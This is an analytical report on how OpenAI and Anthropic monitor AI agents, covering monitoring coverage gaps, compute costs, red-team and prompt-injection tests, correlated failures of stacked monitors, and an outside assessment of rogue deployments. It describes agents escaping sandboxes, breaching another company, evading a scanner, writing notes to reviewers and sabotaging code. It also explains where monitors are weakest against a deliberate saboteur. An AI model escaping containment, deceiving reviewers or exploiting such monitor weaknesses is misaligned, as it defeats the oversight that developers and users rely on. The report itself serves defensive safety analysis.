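This rule requires a reason to continue a run. It extends refusing by default from single calls to whole runs, so staff who are unsure should stop the run even if they can't say what is wrong. OpenAI had reason to want such a rule. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June. The run continued after the alert, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

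The pause still depends on people. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time, but OpenAI says only that it expects staff to stop the run. Later in August, the company said it was working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responded to a page, and that its eventual goal was a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

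If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep working for an hour after the system first flags a problem. The detectors run while the model is still writing, but the agent doesn't wait for the investigators. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The system therefore complements a pre-execution check, but can't replace one where a single action could do serious damage.

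#### The cost of reading everything

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference here means the computation models use to produce output, excluding training updates. The figure varies widely between kinds of work. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the overall increase would be 10%, but The Next Web notes that the company hasn't disclosed the share it monitors.

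Repeated review of a long trajectory is expensive because the record keeps growing. Suppose each of n steps adds t tokens, and a monitor rereads the whole record after every step. The number of tokens it reads is:

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2

If a monitor rereads the whole record at every step, a task with 500 steps of 1,000 tokens each requires it to read about 125 million tokens. Reading the record once at the end takes 500,000 tokens, about a 250th as many, and rereading it after every 50 steps takes 2.75 million. Software can reuse much of the earlier processing, as Anthropic's two-stage monitor does, but some of the computation remains, and it grows faster than the length of the task.

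An operator can therefore save a lot by checking less often, which lengthens the delay, or by having a cheap detector decide when a more expensive model should read the record. OpenAI's August design uses a cheap detector. Like Anthropic's fast stage, this detector limits what the later stages can catch.

#### Changes by October

OpenAI had promised more detail and published it on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system now had four layers and a partial remedy for misses at the first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first-layer detectors don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) says the company does this because it is still working out whether the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

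The sample is more useful for measuring what the detectors miss than for preventing harm. If the detectors always miss some kind of harm, a single instance has a 5% chance of reaching the second layer. With 14 independent instances, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 51%. But each harmful case reviewers find in the sample represents about 20 that the detectors missed, so OpenAI can estimate how many harmful cases the first layer misses in real traffic, provided that the second layer recognises the harm. In March, OpenAI had no confident estimate of this kind for its coding-agent monitor.

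OpenAI skips the first layer for its employees' use of Codex and for reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This work goes straight to the second layer, a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It reviews them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Reviewing at that point is sensible because the summary may leave out the evidence. A turn can still last a long time, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart.

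If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read transcripts from before the summaries, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before the system decides whether to alert a person.

These outside records matter because even a whole trajectory can be too small a unit to check. OpenAI found that in the July incident, agents with separate tasks had shared discoveries and divided up work. One agent might look for a flaw, another for a password, and a third might use both. A monitor that read each trajectory separately could miss the plan, just as a monitor that reads each action separately misses a harmful sequence. Network logs that cover many agents can show that they are all using the same unexpected channel.

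The table compares how quickly OpenAI's systems can respond.

| System | When it reviews | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review in Codex | Before the call runs | The call doesn't run |
| Monitor for the long-running model, July 2026 | During the session | The monitor can pause the session and alert the user |
| Coding-agent monitor, March 2026 | Within 30 minutes after the session ends | Staff investigate serious cases |
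| Research monitoring, August 2026 | At every token, with an alert within 30 minutes of a concern | For the gravest alerts, staff rule out danger within 30 minutes or pause the run |
| Advanced training runs and internal Codex, October 2026 | At the end of each turn and at each summary | An investigating agent examines the case and may alert staff |

#### A replay and a real case

OpenAI tested the October system on the recorded activity from the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff who acted on the alert would have had ample time to stop the agents.

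Diario TI points out that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour. The replay therefore usefully shows that OpenAI has addressed a failure it knows about, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

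A real case from September is more persuasive because nobody had prepared the monitors for it. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the containment. The monitor did not prevent the first connection, but it kept the model's time on the internet short. This is only one case, and it is known because the monitor caught it.

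### Actions that no monitor reviewed

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that neither the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour nor its Auto-review system ran on those tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

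In March, OpenAI's coding-agent monitor missed less than 0.1% of the traffic it was meant to cover, mainly in unusual or local set-ups. That percentage was a share of internal coding work, but the tests that went wrong in July were research. A company can therefore report coverage of more than 99.9% and still have no monitor on its most dangerous work, if that work isn't in the total. A useful coverage figure has to start from a list of every place where a model can use tools.

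OpenAI did monitor some research. It says it concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and hadn't applied monitoring to all inference and training runs with tools. It is natural to spend a limited budget on the greatest risks, but an agent in an unmonitored test can attempt any number of harmful actions with no monitor to catch them. Where a monitor is running, even one that misses 17% of harmful actions has a good chance of catching an agent that attempts several.

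Tests of dangerous abilities are especially prone to such gaps. To measure the most a model can do, testers remove some of its usual protections and let it work for longer, before they know how capable it is. If a company bases its monitoring on a model's measured capability, the result that would justify closer monitoring arrives only after the riskiest runs. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and only then extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It would be safer to assume, until the results are in, that a new model is at least as dangerous as the strongest one before it.

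An agent can also create a gap. Codex's reviewer depends on the agent requesting to leave the sandbox, so it never reviews an action that leaves through an unknown hole. The long-running model that published its results made no such request. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that companies shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A monitor that reads all of an agent's activity, both inside the sandbox and at its edge, might detect the agent searching for a hole before it finds one. The long-running model searched for about an hour.

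OpenAI has since widened its coverage in stages. In August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Diario TI reported that by late October OpenAI monitored every training run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. According to the same report, it also monitored all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI said that it monitored its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

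The remaining gap is now mostly in work by less capable models and in some use outside the company. That is defensible as long as OpenAI ranks its models' capabilities correctly. However, this account comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't check it without a list of runs to compare with the monitoring logs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, and that documentation would naturally include such a list.

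A technical rule would be more dependable than a list. Claude Code denies an action when its monitor returns no verdict, but this protects only sessions in which someone has switched the monitor on. A researcher who starts a test with different software and forgets the monitor gets no refusals and no warning. An operator could enforce the requirement where actions take effect, such as at the edge of the virtual machine, where Hempel and colleagues place their monitor, or at the network gateway. If the gateway carried traffic only from runs with a working monitor, a test started without one would stop instead of running unwatched. The gateway would then become a target, and it would have to meet Anderson's requirement that nobody, including the agent, can tamper with it.

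## What the tests show about deliberate sabotage

A monitor that reviewed every action might still fail against a model that means harm. Most published catch rates come from agents that were trying to help or from test cases written by people or software. Anthropic tuned its monitor to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, though it says the defence applies whatever caused the action.

An agent's motive affects which actions it attempts, so it can change the catch rate, which is an average over many actions. For any single action, the motive makes no difference to what the command does. A command that erases a shared database is the same whether the agent misread its instructions or wanted the data gone.

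### When the model chooses its actions

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of one kind of harmful action and 40% of another. If 90% of an overeager agent's harmful actions are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the monitor misses 8.5% of them overall (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). A model that means harm and has guessed where the monitor is weak could attempt only the second kind, and the monitor would miss 40% of its harmful actions. Against such a model, the monitor's highest miss rate matters more than its average, but testers can measure miss rates only for the kinds of harm they have thought of.

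Tests give a fair sample of an overeager agent's behaviour, because it does something reckless when it meets an obstacle, whether in a test or in real work. But a scheming model can choose when to act, so it could behave well until it had a good opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

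A model can adjust its behaviour to a reviewer without having a hostile plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments during training. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. OpenAI's long-running model went further and avoided a scanner to finish its task. Tests on ordinary overeager agents may therefore overstate how well checks work on a persistent agent, even one with no hostile goal.

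*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes frontier models deliberately sabotaging code in simulations. Neither Claude Code's monitor nor Codex's reviewer normally checks edits to a project's source files, so code review and testing are the main ways to find a deliberate bug. A high catch rate for dangerous commands is not evidence that a monitor would catch this kind of sabotage.

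In one respect, a saboteur is easier to stop than an overeager agent, because it has more to lose from a single failure. If the sabotage requires three harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 40% chance of missing each one, all three get through 6.4% of the time. A model that expects to lose its access after one failed attempt might not try at all.

This advantage depends on someone recognising the attempt. Claude Code and Codex usually return a refusal to the agent and let it continue. Most refusals are false alarms or stop overeager actions, so a blocked act of sabotage would probably look like another false alarm or overeager action. Anthropic has built a check for its evaluations that responds in a way better suited to deliberate harm. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action before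 it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Apollo Research's pilot

Anthropic invited Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, to look for weaknesses in auto mode during a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the attacks came from three datasets, which covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats.

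Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo retested the monitor on a held-out set that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out results are more convincing than the results on attacks Anthropic had seen, because it could have fitted its changes to those attacks. On the held-out set, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate there had also started at 12%, it would have caught 6 more attacks in every 100 and missed almost 2 that it used to catch, leaving a miss rate of about 8%. That is still a clear improvement, but nobody can calculate a confidence interval for it without knowing the number of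 attacks.

Anthropic describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The figure may not apply to a scheming model either. Apollo's attacks show how the monitor judges particular hostile actions, but the agents in those sessions didn't choose those actions. A scheming model could choose different ones or act at a different moment.

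Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) says the pilot also used fixed benchmarks and a more dynamic form of testing, but it gives no results for either. It also raises the question of whether a monitor should intervene when an agent introduces a risky change or only when someone runs or publishes it. Intervening early blocks more harmless work, but a monitor that waits for a few final steps has fewer chances to stop the harm, and one miss may be enough for a saboteur to succeed.

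Apollo recommends repeating such tests when a developer releases a new monitor or when the models become riskier. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it develops its own monitor and offers these tests to other developers. The advice is still sensible, since an unchanged monitor can become less effective when the agent it reviews changes.

A better test would use a model that misbehaves without a script. Anthropic has trained a possible candidate on 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic used it to study how cheating in training affects behaviour. Researchers could also measure how many of its harmful actions auto mode would stop, although a model pursuing high scores may be less patient than one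 with a long-term plan.

### Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection test

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well Claude Code and Codex resisted prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud.

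| | Attacks that succeeded with the check on | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% for each model | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. If the 0.09% attack success rate without it is an average over the same three models, it represents 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and a much worse monitor could also have brought the rate down to 0%.

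In the test, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was about 69% lower with Codex's Auto-review than in its Full Access mode. Full Access mode also removes the sandbox, so part of the difference may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

The comparison between the companies has other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Trajectory Labs also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at least one step below theirs. The attackers had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the 5.83% figure is for an older version.

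Another test gives a better idea of what auto mode adds. The Decoder reports that browser-based attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.7% of cases without auto mode and in none with it. But auto mode also scans incoming content for planted instructions, and the published figures don't separate that scan's effect from the monitor's.

#### What zero successes can prove

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a limit found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. The same limit applies to a search that finds no sabotage. For 720 independent attempts, it is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios 10 times, and an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two, and finding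 it would require results for each scenario.

Both limits also depend on future attacks resembling the ones in the test. Attackers who can adapt and keep trying do better than fixed test sets suggest. For example, Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in one attempt and 20.0% within 15.

Neither limit applies to sabotage. People who plant an instruction usually don't know what the user has asked for, so an agent that follows it tends to do something unrelated to its task. A model that sabotages its own task has the user's request and the whole session in its context, so it can take an action that fits the task. Sabotage also doesn't require a planted instruction, so auto mode's scan of incoming content would find nothing.

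### Why stacked checks miss the same things

An operator who distrusts one monitor may add another. Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers "compound", because a successful injection has to get past the scan and then the monitor. If two checks each miss 17% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9%. A third such check would reduce this to about 0.5%.

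Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable in the same way, by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

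The programs were individually good, and six of them never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and sometimes as many as eight did. That is about ten times as many cases as there would have been if the failures were unrelated. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so programmers who hadn't copied from each other still made mistakes on the same inputs.

Different monitors can also find the same cases difficult. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are hard to judge, and each monitor misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Each monitor misses 17% of harmful actions overall. In the table, the monitors' errors are independent within each group of cases, and the operator blocks an action if any monitor flags it.

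| Number of monitors | Miss rate if all misses were unrelated | Miss rate with hard and easy cases | Miss rate on hard cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 51% |

The second monitor helps, but much less than multiplying the average miss rates suggests. The third adds little, because most of the remaining misses are hard cases. The last column applies to a saboteur that knows which cases are hard and attempts only those. Three monitors that seem to miss 1 harmful action in 200 would miss half of that saboteur's attempts.

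Mistakes by monitors from the same model family probably overlap more than this example assumes, because similar training can give them the same blind spots. Auto mode's monitor is itself a Claude model, so a second Claude monitor might well repeat its mistakes. Models from one family might also share a goal, whereas the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment were all accidental.

Even very different reviewers' misses overlap to some extent. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, 110 dangerous commands got past both the tester and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The excess is small, but the testers missed so many commands that it could not have been much larger.

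Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different information or work in different ways. Auto mode's scan and monitor differ in this way against prompt injection, since the scan reads the incoming text and the monitor never does. Of the two, only the monitor guards against a model that sabotages its own task. A sandbox would be a more useful second layer against sabotage, because the operating system blocks forbidden network connections however persuasive the agent's request is. Comparing the agent's activity with network logs also helps, provided that the agent can't alter the logs.

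An operator can measure the overlap between two checks' misses by running both on the same harmful actions and counting those that both miss. Multiplying two published miss rates doesn't give this number. The measured overlap applies only to the actions in the test, so it could be too low for a model that deliberately chooses actions that are hard to catch.

### What developers claim

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". They recommend other methods for that, including chain-of-thought monitoring, and don't expect systems like Auto-review to guarantee protection even against ordinary failures.

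Monitoring the chain of thought may be getting harder. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to work out what the model is doing, for example from its written reasoning. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing in the same document that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, deliberately performing worse than it can, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

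OpenAI treats the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer against misaligned behaviour "that is detected". As evidence of better alignment, it reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags, so the flag count alone doesn't show that Astra is better aligned.

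Anthropic argues similarly in its risk reports. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it relies on internal monitoring and security controls, but also on its belief that the model has no dangerous coherent goals. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and lists four general claims in Anthropic's argument. The first two are that Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals and that its assessments found no evidence of them.

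Both companies therefore mainly claim that their models are unlikely to attempt sabotage, not that their monitors would stop it. This is a reasonable basis for a low estimate of the overall risk. But the monitors matter most if that claim is wrong, which is also when their test results are least informative.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It reported that the model had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic hoped to extend its internal monitoring and to account for models better at subverting it.

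### An outside assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is less reassuring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they monitored these models. METR then assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

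METR organised the evidence by means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

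METR's judgement doesn't include a catch rate for any pre-execution check, and METR didn't report that such a deployment had happened. But METR used evidence about the models as well as their safeguards, including an exercise in which a red team worked inside Anthropic. Its judgement is therefore more relevant to sabotage than a score on a fixed set of commands.

METR's independence had limits. The companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, and they could have details removed. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.
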